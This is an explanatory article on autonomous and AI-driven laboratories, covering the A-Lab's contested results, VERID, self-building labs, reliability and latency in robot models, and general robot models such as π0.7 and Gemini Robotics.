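Much of the critics' case was about the X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks, and chemists identify it by adjusting a model crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones. The A-Lab's software did this automatically, and they thought some of its matches were too poor to support its identifications.

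The critics also objected that the predictions behind the targets had put each element in its own fixed places in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same places at random. A compound predicted to be new and ordered may therefore turn out, when made, to be a disordered one that chemists already know. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. They thought this problem applied to about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

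Ceder replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. The authors later had to correct the paper, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

The critics had few objections to the robots, which mixed, heated and X-rayed powders for 17 days. The weak step was interpreting the results, which happens on a computer, so better software could fix it without better robots. Until then, speeding up a laboratory mostly produces doubtful results sooner, and the errors can also affect the choice of later experiments.

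### The night shift at Berkeley and Ginkgo

The A-Lab is still running in 2026. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

According to Scientific American, the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots can't make a furnace work faster, so most of the gain presumably comes from handling many samples at once and working around the clock. But a laboratory this fast also loses more work when it stops. If a rack jams at midnight and nobody notices until eight, the A-Lab loses eight hours, equivalent to about 800 hours of a researcher's work.

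Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, builds its laboratory out of carts that each carry an instrument and a robotic arm. The company can rearrange the carts or reprogram them to carry out a different series of steps. At a demonstration in February 2026, visitors to a conference suggested experiments in plain language in the morning, and by the afternoon the laboratory was running dozens at once. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, compares the laboratory to Waymo's self-driving cars of five years ago, which already carried passengers without a driver, but only in a small part of Arizona.

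Ginkgo also let an OpenAI model run experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. After several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% below a published benchmark. The model also kept the records. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says "the really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry the model had written.

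This is good evidence that an AI model can direct a large series of experiments. But mixing small amounts of liquid in plastic plates is about the easiest physical work in a biology laboratory, and people still handled the reagents.

### VERID and the false success

Google's VERID system lets AI agents use a liquid-handling robot. It maintains a virtual copy of the workbench, called a digital twin, that tracks the position of every container, the amount of liquid in every well and the number of unused pipette tips. VERID tests each set of commands an agent writes on the twin first, and the robot moves only if they pass.

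*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of VERID with dyes and water. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipettes into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the command because the pipettes needed 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven pipettes.

The simulation did not reveal a subtler problem. An agent had to dilute dyes by half, 11 times in a row, but each step diluted most of them by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent noticed this from the measurements and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched a video taken from the side and saw that the pipettes were drawing liquid from the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected. Each transfer carried over about 69% of the dye instead of 50%. If that happened at all 11 steps,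 the last well would contain about 35 times the intended amount of dye ((0.69/0.5)^11 ≈ 35).

Some pipette tips were also pressing against the bottom, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how they mixed the liquid, which brought the dilution factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. The agent found the symptom and fixed the problem, but it needed a person to find the cause.

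Google has also used VERID to look for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't really recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

A control is a comparison that should come out negative if the explanation is right. For example, a biologist might repeat the test without myoglobin. If the signal is just as strong, the molecule is probably sticking to something else, such as the plastic. Without a control, the system would have kept improving molecules that stick to the wrong thing.

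Zhang doesn't say whether the system or a person thought of adding the control. If the system did, it handled some of the checking that the A-Lab lacked in 2023. Google calls VERID a research prototype and still has researchers review the molecules, check the protocols and watch the robot.

### A laboratory that builds its own equipment

VERID's agents work with equipment that people have already connected. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted AI to do the connecting too. They gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra photographs of a laboratory in Toronto, the model numbers of its instruments and access to their controls. The agent built a digital twin of the room, wrote the missing control software, and practised movements in simulation before trying them on real robot arms.

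The agent then ran an experiment to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. A liquid-handling robot carried out 236 commands to fill a 96-well plate. A robot arm took the plate to a sealing machine and then to an instrument that heated it and measured its glow for eight hours. In another test, a stirring device had no suitable holder for the vials, so the agent designed one, 3D-printed it and used a robot arm to press it into place.

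People still had a lot to do. They made the stock solutions for the quantum dots in a fume hood, pipetted them into a plate and put the plate on the robot. They also approved the agent's plan. On another machine, an operator had to help work out how far to lower a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it. The system's several agents sometimes disagreed and kept repeating themselves until a person settled the matter.

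Bai and colleagues showed their most ambitious ideas only in simulation, such as a mobile robot that carries a sample through a building and takes the lift to an instrument on another floor. The parts that worked on real machines could still save a lot of labour. PNNL (2026) reports that preparing a single experiment for one of its laboratory robots can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer. Connecting a laboratory's instruments usually takes weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026). Anthropic says its standard, which lets AI agents control instruments, cuts this to hours or minutes if the instruments have a programmable interface.

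### Levels of autonomy

Researchers rate autonomous laboratories on scales adapted from those used for self-driving cars. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a six-level scale for large shared facilities such as X-ray sources.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing by itself |
| 1 | Scripted | Follows fixed commands, even if the sample is ruined |
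| 2 | Reflexive | Adjusts itself to simple readings, for example to focus a beam |
| 3 | Heuristic | Finds and measures features that scientists have told it to look for |
| 4 | Supervisory | Plans a series of experiments, which a person can veto |
| 5 | Autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results without people |

Le Houx puts the A-Lab at level 5, the top of the scale. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar five-level scale but puts both the A-Lab and Adam at level IV. The graduate student's midnight alerts suggest that the lower rating is more accurate for the A-Lab.

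Neither scale is much use for judging the physical bottleneck. Le Houx designed his to measure how much of the thinking the system has taken over from people, and deliberately left out mechanical complexity, so a laboratory could reach level 5 and still need someone to refill it every few hours. It would be more useful to know how many times per hundred experiments a person has to correct, refill or repair the system, and how long the laboratory stands idle each time.

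Staffing is a rough measure of how much laboratory work still needs people. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley uses a $1 million autonomous system to grow and study microbes from the guts of cattle. The system runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The team is small, but the laboratory might do very little without it.

### What goes wrong

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, review self-driving laboratories that work with soft materials, such as gels and polymers. When these laboratories fail, it is more often because the software proposes an experiment they can't carry out, and seldom because its choices are slightly worse than they could be. For example, a mixture may separate into layers, set before the robot has finished with it, or clog the dispenser.

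Other failures build up slowly. Instruments drift, chemicals age and the room gets warmer or colder, so the same recipe gives a different result a month later. Software that assumes nothing has changed may attribute the difference to the recipe. The review therefore recommends recording failed experiments along with their causes, so that the software can learn what to avoid.

Bai and colleagues found that some devices didn't report errors, so the agent couldn't tell success from failure. A jammed rack delays the A-Lab by part of a night, but if a pipette delivers too little liquid without reporting an error, the results can mislead researchers for months.

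Robots also fail at tasks that any student could do. *Labference* (2026) tests them on weighing in a simulated laboratory. An unknown sample sits on a balance, and the robot has to bring the reading up to a target by adding a single weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the balance shows 170 grams and the target is 180, the robot needs the 10-gram weight.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
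|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 are robot models of the kind called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. A robot that picked a weight at random would be right 25% of the time, so there is no sign that either model had learned to subtract. They could often pick up a weight and put it on the balance, but it was usually the wrong one.

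The GPT-driven system always chose correctly and failed only when it dropped the weight. But it needed about 30 minutes of computing for about 50 seconds of movement, and the simulation paused while the model computed, whereas a real reaction would have continued. Ten trials are also too few to estimate reliability precisely, since a system that succeeds in eight of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

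### Fifty steps in a row

Even small failure rates matter in a long protocol. If each of the n steps in a protocol works with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that the whole protocol finishes without help is p^n.

| Reliability of each step | 50 steps finish unaided | 500 steps finish unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13% | Almost never |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
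| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would need help in about seven out of eight runs of a 50-step protocol. If the protocol were ten times longer, the robot would have to fail about a tenth as often at each step to need help at the same rate.

Steps in a real protocol are not equally reliable, so an average reliability per step can be misleading. If 49 steps never fail and one works half the time, the protocol finishes half the time, and engineers should work on that one step.

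How much work a robot has to repeat after a failure also makes a big difference. If each step works 96% of the time, a robot that must start again after every failure will need about 167 steps on average to complete a 50-step protocol, compared with about 52 if it can repeat just the failed step. VERID can avoid starting again because it keeps track of the state of the bench. When a communication failure interrupted a test on the fourth of four dyes, the system carried on from there instead of repeating the first three. A spoiled sample is harder to recover from, since repeating the last step won't restore it.

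Robots can also compensate for unreliable movements by detecting and correcting their mistakes. If a robot corrects 90% of its failures, steps that are 96% reliable become effectively 99.6% reliable, and a 50-step protocol finishes without human help 82% of the time instead of 13%. Improving recovery may be easier than preventing every mistake, but a robot can recover only from failures it can detect.

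As laboratories get faster, they need more human help unless they also become more reliable. A laboratory that runs a hundred 50-step protocols a day, with each step succeeding 99.9% of the time, will have about five failures a day. At a thousand protocols a day, it will have about 50 failures. If each failure takes a person 15 minutes to handle, that is more than 12 hours of work a day.

### Rescue by remote control

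One way to make interventions cheaper is to let people do them remotely. Wu and colleagues, mostly at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, staged three faults with a real robot arm: the arm had stopped halfway through moving a glass vial, a vial holder was missing, and the arm had dropped a vial. Six people with little experience of remote control then tried to fix the faults using a camera on the arm and a 3D mouse, a knob they could push, tilt and twist.

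Wu and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the arm. When the knob controlled every movement, people fixed the fault in about 71% of attempts. When separate keys handled two of the rotations, they succeeded in about 80% and were about 26 seconds faster. Many failures happened because the arm stretched too far, hit itself or twisted into a position it couldn't easily leave.

An 80% rescue rate would raise the share of 50-step protocols that finish without anyone entering the room from 13% to 67%, if each step is 96% reliable and somebody notices every fault. Practice should raise the rescue rate further. In a second test, eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up two markers. On each of the first two attempts, fewer than half succeeded, but everyone did on the sixth.

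These faults were simpler than many real ones, and a remote operator with a single gripper can't replace a broken pump. But in a demonstration, an operator used the arm to wipe up a pretend chemical spill, tidy glassware, throw away sharp waste and clean a whiteboard. One person could in principle look after several laboratories this way, and a company could employ operators in different time zones so that nobody has to work at night.

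### Specialised machines or general robots

The most productive automated laboratories use specialised machines. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week by moving 1,536-well plates through the same cycle of growing, treating and photographing cells. But a machine like this can't switch to grinding powders, and engineers may need months to build a new one. Lee and colleagues had to design custom parts even for their small battery-testing robot.

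A general robot would use the instruments and benches that laboratories already have. Many of these are easier for people to use than for robots. In the A-Lab's early days, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Whether a specialised machine or a general robot saves more labour depends on how often a laboratory repeats an experiment. Suppose the specialised machine needs 200 hours of human work to set up and another six minutes for each run. The general robot takes only two hours to instruct, but someone has to help it for an hour in every run.

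| System | Setup (hours) | Help per run (hours) | Total for 10 runs (hours) | Total for 1,000 runs (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised machine | 200 | 0.1 | 201 | 300 |
| General robot | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1,002 |
| Specialised machine that AI helps to set up | 5 | 0.1 | 6 | 105 |

With these made-up figures, the general robot saves labour for up to 220 runs. That would suit much academic research, where scientists often change what they do. But if AI cut the specialised machine's setup time to five hours, the general robot would save labour only for three runs or fewer. Better AI could therefore make general robots less necessary in laboratories, at least where the instruments already have programmable controls.

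The two approaches can also be combined. Bai and colleagues' agent learned to load a plate into a chemical analyser designed for people, which required pulling open a spring-loaded drawer and placing the plate to within a fraction of a millimetre. Reasoning about every movement was too slow for a chemical experiment, so once the agent found a working method, it wrote an ordinary program to repeat it and took over again only when something unexpected happened.

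Specialised machines will still jam, spill and run out of ingredients. These problems are varied and, in a good laboratory, rare, so building a separate machine for each makes little sense. A general-purpose robot could be very useful even if it were slow, since clearing a jam in ten minutes at midnight is much better than waiting until morning for a person. But it would have to work reliably around fragile glass and dangerous chemicals, or it would cause accidents itself.

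## Controlling a robot in real time with a large model

Unlike the simulated weighing test, a real laboratory doesn't pause while a model computes. A language model's answer to a chemistry question is just as good after ten seconds as after one, because the question hasn't changed. But a robot model works from a camera image, and while it computes, liquids keep flowing, a dropped vial keeps falling and the robot's arm keeps moving. By the time the model outputs a movement, the scene may have changed too much for that movement to be suitable.

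A robot also needs a steady supply of commands. Many robot arms take one every 20 milliseconds, and large models can't compute that fast. For example, π0, a robot model with three billion parameters, spends 46 milliseconds processing its input on a powerful graphics card before it starts to work out a movement (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*).

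### From the camera to the motors

Latency is the delay between a sensor reading and the action based on it. Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence measured the sources of this delay on two kinds of robot. After the camera takes an image, the robot's computer shrinks it and sends it over a network to a workstation. The model there computes the next movements and sends them back, and the robot's controller passes them to the motors.

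| Stage | Mobile robot (ms) | Fixed robot (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the image | 11 | 1 |
| Network | 21 | 7 |
| Model | 97 | 97 |
| Other | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 139 | 109 |

The model accounts for most of the latency on both robots. The mobile robot is slower mainly because of its network connection and its small onboard computer. The camera and motors can add a little more latency. For example, if a camera takes 30 images a second, the newest image may be 33 milliseconds old.

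Suppose the total delay between capturing an image and responding to it is 200 milliseconds. At 50 commands a second, the robot carries out ten commands in that time. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres, so a model that uses the hand's position in the image as its current position will be wrong by more than the width of a 96-well plate. At 5 millimetres a second, the error would be only one millimetre, so the simplest remedy is to move slowly.

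### Action chunks

To avoid gaps between commands, most robot models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, instead of one movement at a time. π0.5, the model Black and colleagues used, outputs 50 movements at once, enough for one second. The robot usually carries out about half of them before the model computes a new chunk from a fresh image. Chunks also make the robot more consistent, because the model doesn't recompute its approach every 20 milliseconds. But the robot can't respond to anything new while it is carrying out a chunk.

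The robot usually stops at the end of each chunk of actions and waits for the next. In Black and colleagues' tests, it moved for 500 milliseconds and then waited for about 90, so it stood still about 15% of the time. With another 200 milliseconds of latency, it would stand still 37% of the time. The stops make its motion jerky and can cause mistakes, because the demonstrations the model learned from didn't include these pauses. A robot that is balancing or catching something can't stop at all.

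An alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, but the two chunks may be incompatible. Suppose the old chunk takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, its hand has to jump from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths doesn't solve this, since the average may go through the obstacle.

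### Real-time chunking, step by step

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. With their settings for the real robots, it works like this:

1. After the robot has carried out 25 of the 50 movements in a chunk, the system takes a new image and starts computing the next 50.
2. It estimates how many commands the robot will carry out in the meantime, using the longest of its recent delays. Suppose the answer is six.
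3. It fixes the first six movements of the new chunk to match the next six in the old one, because the robot will make those movements anyway.
4. The old chunk has 19 more movements. The system steers the new chunk towards them, strongly at first and then less and less, so the robot can still change course.
5. The model chooses the last 25 movements freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from its seventh movement.

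Real-time chunking works like software that fills in a missing part of a photograph to match the rest. π0.5 starts each chunk of movements as random numbers and refines them in several passes. In each pass, the method corrects the numbers towards the movements the robot is already set to make. These corrections raise the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks involving movements like throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 trials for each setting. It handled delays best, and its lead over the next-best method grew as the delay increased.

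They then tested it on six real tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. They ran each method ten times per task at each delay and measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken.

| Added latency | Real-time chunking | Stopping between chunks | Averaging chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest throughput | Lower | Lower |
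| 100 ms | No loss | Slower | Shook so much that the robot shut down |
| 200 ms | No loss | Slower still | Shook so much that the robot shut down |

Real-time chunking's lead over stopping between chunks was statistically significant only with added latency. It also finished tasks sooner when Black and colleagues left the pauses out of the timing, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. But robots that stopped between chunks often completed about as much of a task in the end, because they could try again. The exception was the candle task, where the robot had only one chance to light the match and real-time chunking succeeded much more often.

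### Training a model to expect delays

Real-time chunking helps a robot cope with the model's computing time, but it also adds to that time. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) avoid the added time by simulating the delay during training. They give the model the first few movements of a human demonstration as already decided and train it to produce only the rest. They vary the number of decided movements randomly from zero to ten, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

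In tests where a robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the new version was about as fast and successful as the original, but its latency was 108 milliseconds rather than 135. In simulation, it did better than the original when the delay was two or more commands. Its main drawback is that engineers have to choose the range of delays before training.

A model that sees its earlier movements may also learn to copy them. Successive movements are usually similar, so copying is often a good guess, but it makes the robot rely less on the camera. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a fix in which only the movements right after the committed ones can use them, so the model has to base later movements on other information, such as the image.

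*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) predicts the robot's position from the commands it is about to carry out. If these will move the hand 10 centimetres, VLASH adds 10 centimetres to the hand's current position and gives the model the result along with the latest image. This removes almost all of the error in the earlier example, but it doesn't predict how anything else in the scene will move.

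A robot returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves from a person with VLASH, but none with stopping, simple switching or real-time chunking. Tang and colleagues calculate that VLASH cuts the worst-case reaction time from about 550 milliseconds to between 46 and 65, depending on the graphics card. Most of that gain comes from computing continuously instead of waiting for a chunk to end, since real-time chunking also gets down to about 100 milliseconds when it computes continuously.

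### Smooth motion is not fast reaction

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. If something happens just after the camera takes an image, the robot won't respond until the model has processed the next image. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work out the average reaction time. Let L be the latency and E the time the robot spends carrying out movements from each chunk. Then

average reaction time when stopping between chunks = 1.5L + 0.5E

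average reaction time when computing during movement = L + 0.5E

With a latency of 100 milliseconds and 500 milliseconds of movement per chunk, a robot that stops to compute each chunk takes an average of 400 milliseconds to react, and one that computes while moving takes 350. The second robot moves much more smoothly but reacts only 50 milliseconds sooner. To react much faster, it needs to compute new chunks more often as well as more quickly.

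Lu and colleagues noticed that the first movements in a chunk are easier to predict than later ones. FASTER therefore finishes the first movement in one pass instead of the usual ten and sends it to the robot immediately, while the model continues refining the rest. For π0.5 on a powerful graphics card, this reduces the average reaction time from 130 to 112 milliseconds. The reaction time falls from 180 to 78 milliseconds for X-VLA, a model that spends more of its time on these passes.

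*FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) reduces π0.5's average further, to 70 milliseconds. It keeps a queue of chunks at different stages of refinement. Each pass improves all of them and finishes one, so the robot doesn't have to wait for ten passes.

These averages were calculated by putting measured computing times into the formula, not by timing robots' responses to surprises. They are still short compared with the 200 to 250 milliseconds that people typically take to react to something they see. People can play table tennis despite this delay because they predict where the ball will go, and robots may also gain more from predicting better than from reacting a few milliseconds faster.

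### Longer delays

In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) compared several of these methods using the same small robot model. The results below are for 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. At 50 commands a second, a delay of 20 commands is 400 milliseconds.

| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a delay of 20 commands |
|---|---|---|
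| Switching chunks with no correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delay | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 adds a small network that uses the newest image to adjust the planned movement before every command. It held up best, probably because it never relies on an old image alone. VLASH's result is too favourable because the test supplied the robot's true future position, which VLASH would otherwise have to estimate.

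*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that real-time chunking and its trained versions lose a lot of performance at high latency. Black and colleagues did not see this loss on real robots at a latency of around 300 milliseconds, but they used a larger model and different tasks, so it is unclear how much delay real-time chunking can handle in general.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Engineers can also split the model in two. A large part interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, and a small part turns the latest interpretation into movements much more often. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) found that the large part of one such system took about 319 milliseconds and the small part took under 5.

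In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lets engineers use a bigger model without slowing the robot down. They increased the large part from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which raised its computing time from 53 to 193 milliseconds. The same increase would slow an ordinary robot model from 9.7 updates a second to 4.1, but DASH stayed at 20.

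| Size of the large part (parameters) | Success of the ordinary model | Success of DASH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 62.7% | 65.9% |

DASH did better at every size, but each figure comes from only about 250 simulated trials, so any one of the gaps could be due to chance. The biggest version of DASH did no better than the smallest, so the test doesn't show that a bigger planner improves performance.

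The split system needed training on out-of-date interpretations. Without it, the system did slightly worse than the ordinary model at three of the four sizes. The small part also needed to process fresh images itself. With four billion parameters, DASH succeeded 69.5% of the time when it did, and 55.0% when it relied on the large part to process them.

On a real humanoid robot, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick up and place an object, compared with 16 of 24 for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement mostly to a better way of lining up successive chunks. They also note that the objects barely moved in any of their tests.

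Google DeepMind separates planning from movement control over longer periods. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model that breaks a task lasting several minutes into steps and directs a separate, faster model that controls the movements. A few seconds of delay in planning the next minute is acceptable as long as the faster model can handle small surprises. But if a vial cracks, the faster model may keep carrying it to the next instrument until the planning model detects the crack.

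### Running the model on the robot

A model on the robot itself doesn't depend on a network. Google DeepMind offers a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for robots that have to work without an internet connection or network delays. Agouzoul gives calculated latencies for π0 in different places:

| Where the model runs | Latency (ms) | Delay in commands, at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip nearby, over fast Wi-Fi | 8 | 0 |
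| Consumer graphics card, no network | 31 | 1 |
| Chip designed for robots, on the robot | 53 | 2 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over 4G | 73 | 3 |
| Distant data centre, over 4G and a slow connection | 273 | 13 |

These figures are theoretical, and Black and colleagues measured much longer times with the related π0.5. But they show that running the model on the robot isn't always faster, because a powerful chip in the same building can save more time than a short network delay adds. A laboratory can easily put a computer next to its robots. Running the model on board matters more for robots that travel between buildings or work outdoors, where a lost connection could leave them without commands.

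### Touch and force

Contact between a robot and an object is hard to judge from camera images. *TouchWorld* (2026) lists slipping, grip stability, contact force and the progress of an insertion as examples. These can also change faster than a camera takes pictures.

Suppose a robot lowers a glass vial onto a metal bench at 5 centimetres a second, and every millimetre it travels after contact adds 10 newtons of force. If it takes 139 milliseconds to react, it travels about 7 more millimetres and presses with about 70 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7-kilogram object. If it reacts in 5 milliseconds, the force reaches only 2.5 newtons. Engineers therefore often read force sensors hundreds of times a second or more, while many cameras take about 30 images a second.

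Large robot models discard much of this information. Xiaomi's model converts all its sensor readings to 30 a second. *FAVLA* (2026) warns that slowing force readings to match the model's other inputs can remove important signs of contact and delay corrections. Even a model that receives force readings may respond late, because robots usually carry out each chunk of movements without further feedback (*FA-RDP*, 2026).

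Researchers are adding fast controllers for touch, like the fast part of DASH. In *T-WLA* (2026), a small model uses touch readings to correct the current chunk between camera updates. When plugging something in, for example, a robot uses vision to guide the plug to the socket and touch to detect the resistance as it goes in. FAVLA predicts when the force is about to change and updates the movements more often at those moments.

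Mechanical design can also help. If the gripper holding the vial had a spring that added only 1 newton per millimetre, the robot would press with 7 newtons instead of 70, even with the slow reaction. But a soft gripper positions things less precisely, and it doesn't help a robot judge by feel whether a fuel capsule is right.

### Which laboratory tasks need quick reactions

A robot that carries plates, weighs powder or loads a furnace can stop to compute without ruining the experiment, because most laboratory objects stay where they are put. The time it loses is usually small. If a model-controlled robot took over the four minutes of assembly in Lee and colleagues' battery test and stood still for 15% of that time, removing the pauses would save 36 seconds before a six-day test.

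Delays matter more in pouring, because a robot pouring 5 millilitres a second adds an extra millilitre if it stops 200 milliseconds late. But it can pour more slowly near the end, as chemists do when they add a liquid drop by drop, or use a pump that delivers a set amount. Other routine tasks, like the plate loading that Bai and colleagues' agent turned into an ordinary program, don't need a large model once the robot has learned them.

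Quick reactions matter more when a robot pushes a fragile part into place, catches a slipping vial or handles a live animal. The first two tasks depend mainly on fast touch sensing, which large models still use poorly. Handling an animal also requires fast vision, because animals move unpredictably. A robot working near people must be able to stop quickly too, but a simple safety sensor can trigger the stop without input from a large model.

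Engineers have largely solved smooth motion for tasks in which nothing moves unexpectedly, at least with delays of up to about 200 milliseconds. They have made less progress with sudden changes and delicate contact. Returning 11 of 20 table tennis serves was impressive for a large robot model, but a laboratory couldn't accept that success rate with glassware. Since few laboratory tasks resemble table tennis, latency is probably a smaller obstacle to automating research than choosing the right movement and carrying it out reliably.

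## Whether general robot models are arriving

Chemists may change their experiments from week to week. If each new setup needs custom engineering, as Lee and colleagues' battery tests did, they will often finish sooner by hand.

A general robot model could remove much of this engineering. To be useful in a laboratory, it would have to work on whatever robot the laboratory owns, learn a new task within hours and succeed often enough to run unsupervised. Some developers are trying to build one by training models on recordings of robots at work. Others let a general language model, like the ones that write software, operate a robot through code.

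### Learning from good and bad recordings

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a model trained on internet data to interpret images and text. Developers then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the operator's movements, and the model learns to produce similar movements.

A model that imitates people also imitates their mistakes, so developers often throw away recordings of clumsy attempts. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence kept them and labelled its recordings with their length, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. These labels were part of the instruction during training, so the model could learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. When π0.7 controls a robot, the instruction always specifies quality 5, no mistakes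 and a fairly fast pace.

The labels let Physical Intelligence train on failed attempts, on test runs by its earlier models and on recordings from many different robots. Ai and colleagues tested the labels' effect by training eight models to fold laundry, four with labels and four without. In each group, one model learned from the best 30% of the recordings, one from the best 50%, one from the best 80% and one from all of them. The models with labels kept improving with more data, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the worse recordings could harm the models without labels.

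π0.7 can also work from pictures of the goal. An instruction to open a fridge door doesn't tell a robot how to grip the handle. A separate model therefore generates images of what the robot's cameras should see at the end of the current step, and π0.7 moves the robot towards that result. The system draws new images whenever the step changes, or after four seconds.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

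Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding on a robot with two small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms, but no laundry.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. They folded the shirt successfully in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7 did so in 80%. The model also changed its technique for the larger arms. On the small robot, the operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above.

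This is a good result for a laboratory that owns an unusual robot, although the operators would presumably have improved with practice. An 80% success rate is typical for π0.7 outside its training. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of robot and task.

It is hard to tell how new a task is to a robot model. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task nobody had deliberately taught it. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another source. The model may have combined these with what it had learned from the internet.

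Physical Intelligence's robot completed only part of the task of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer when given a single instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner, without anyone having to operate the arms by remote control. The planner directed the robot about as well as the person had. Chemists could teach a robot a new procedure in much the same way as they teach a student, though a salt that moisture spoils needs more careful handling than a sweet potato.

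### Gemini's light bulbs and trousers

Google DeepMind's robot models also learn from robot data. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the scores DeepMind published for its July model, which controlled a humanoid called Apollo 2 and a two-armed robot called Franka Duo.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
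| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
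| Franka Duo, grippers | Sort various tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The same hand was much better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in. Utomo points out that screwing one in requires the robot to keep the bulb aligned while turning it. Recapping a vial poses the same problem, so a robot like this might open a chemist's sample vials far more reliably than it closes them.

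Parada says that a smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If each example took a minute, a person could record 200 in a little over three hours. That speed would suit a laboratory that changes its experiments every week, if the robot then worked reliably.

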